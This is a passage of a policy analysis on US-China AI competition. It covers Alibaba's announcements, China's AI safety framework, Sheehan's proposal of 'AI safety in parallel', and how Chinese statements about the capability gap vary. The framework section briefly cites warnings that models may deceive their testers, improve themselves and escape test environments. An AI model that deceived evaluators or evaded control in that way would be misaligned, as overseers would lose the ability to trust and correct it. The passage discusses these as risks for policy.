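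On 22 September, two days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, Alibaba said it was developing a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. It also presented new AI chips and announced plans for 20 gigawatts of data centres. Alibaba can't have planned all this in the ten days since Amodei's essay. It may have chosen the date to show that American pressure wasn't working, but its main cloud-computing conference often falls in September anyway.

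Around the same time, Zhipu and Xiaomi showed how their AI systems could improve themselves, the kind of progress that worried Amodei most. American companies were still working on self-improvement too, so the demonstrations are weak evidence that China would exploit an American pause.

In July, before the September argument over slowing down, Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) contrasts this with joining a Western-led slowdown. But the organisation also serves China's wider aim of winning influence in developing countries, which Beijing would pursue regardless of American talk of slowing down.

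### Signs that China worries too

An official Chinese standards body published a new AI safety framework on the same day that Guo complained of fearmongering. It warns that models may improve themselves, deceive their testers and escape from test environments, and that AI could develop faster than humans can anticipate or control. Officials are unlikely to have written it in the two days after Amodei's essay, so they probably had these concerns already.

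The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can examine how those companies trained their models, but no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory during development. A company that kept a dangerous model to itself might avoid much of this scrutiny. China's AI safety association couldn't provide the missing oversight in mid-2025, when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it mostly represented the country abroad and didn't appear set up to test advanced models.

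Chinese experts may also have different worries from Chinese policymakers. A text from Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, says that many specialists in China and the United States share concerns about AI's future, and lists loss of control among the subjects they discuss. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Prensa Libre that existential risk isn't a major topic in Chinese policymaking. He sees more agreement between the two governments on cyberattacks, biological weapons and misuse by terrorists or other non-state groups. The governments could cooperate on all of these without slowing AI development.

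An opinion article in China Daily argued for slowing down a bit to make superintelligence safer. It said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development, so the leader should hold back because it is ahead. Supporters of the lead condition would also have the leader slow first, but only once its lead was secure.

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the Chinese summary of the meeting didn't mention chips, although Beijing had threatened retaliation over them two days earlier. Chinese officials had turned from safety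 to chips in Geneva, but they kept the subjects apart in Shenzhen, at least in public.

Trump offered little in return. He told other leaders at the same gathering that the United States led the world and opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement extends the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons but doesn't affect how fast either country builds AI.

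### Safety without a bargain

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a way for the two countries to cooperate that requires neither a secure lead nor a slowdown by the rival. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The two governments would meet to exchange warnings and methods, such as tests of whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control.

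Some of these methods could also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan would accept that if the safety benefit were much larger than the gain in capability. He thinks America should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable. American officials also wouldn't have to believe Chinese promises. In a long technical discussion, they could tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk, though not whether they would act on it.

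Sheehan points out that over the past four years China has regulated AI in more detail than any other country without dramatically slowing innovation. The Chinese government is clearly willing to restrict its own companies, even if many of its early rules were about controlling information. His approach should work best for precautions that require little sacrifice. It gives a government no reason to accept a long delay that might let its rival overtake it, and Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough.

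He also wants America to walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession wouldn't make AI safe. This is sensible advice for a technical exchange, but it excludes chip controls, the subject the Chinese side raised in Geneva, so Beijing would have to want the exchange for its own sake.

### Does China think it can catch up?

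Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. According to the American broadcaster VOA, he said this makes talks on cooperation harder, and that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries can achieve.

Chinese statements about the gap vary with the audience, so it is hard to know whether he is right about what China believes. In May 2026 China Daily reported that the best American model led by only 2.7%, and quoted the American economist Michael Spence as saying that China had caught up. Chinese executives had said nearly the opposite four months earlier.

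| Who said it | What they said | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| China Daily | China has almost caught up | Prestige, and proof that chip controls don't work |
| Executives in Semafor | China has a slim chance of catching up | Permission to buy American chips |
| Policymakers quoted by Xu | America is already slowing China down | Looser controls, or credit for having slowed |
| Technologists described by Remler | Despair at Mythos | No obvious gain, but the account is second-hand |

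State media are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what it believes. An editor who wanted to please the leadership would have printed much the same articles in September whether Chinese officials feared AI or were indifferent to it. Officials may be more candid in private, but they can also use a conversation with an American researcher to lobby Washington. Spending is harder to fake, though even Alibaba's data centres don't show that the company expects to overtake OpenAI, because it would need them to serve customers even if it remained behind.

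The record since 2024 doesn't fit well with the idea that a longer American lead would make China lose hope and bargain. Stafford and Trager's model lends that idea some support, and one might infer it from McGuire's view, though his reported remarks don't go that far. At the time of the Geneva talks, before DeepSeek had surprised anyone, China looked further behind than it did later, but its officials showed little interest in discussing the most serious risks. By September 2026 its newspapers were claiming near parity, and its government had agreed to regular talks. The evidence that AI was dangerous had also grown, so the narrower gap may have had nothing to do with the agreement.

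The Chinese executives who saw little chance of catching up provide more direct but limited evidence. They complained about the lack of chips and didn't call for both countries to slow down, which suggests that a follower losing hope may first try to get better tools.
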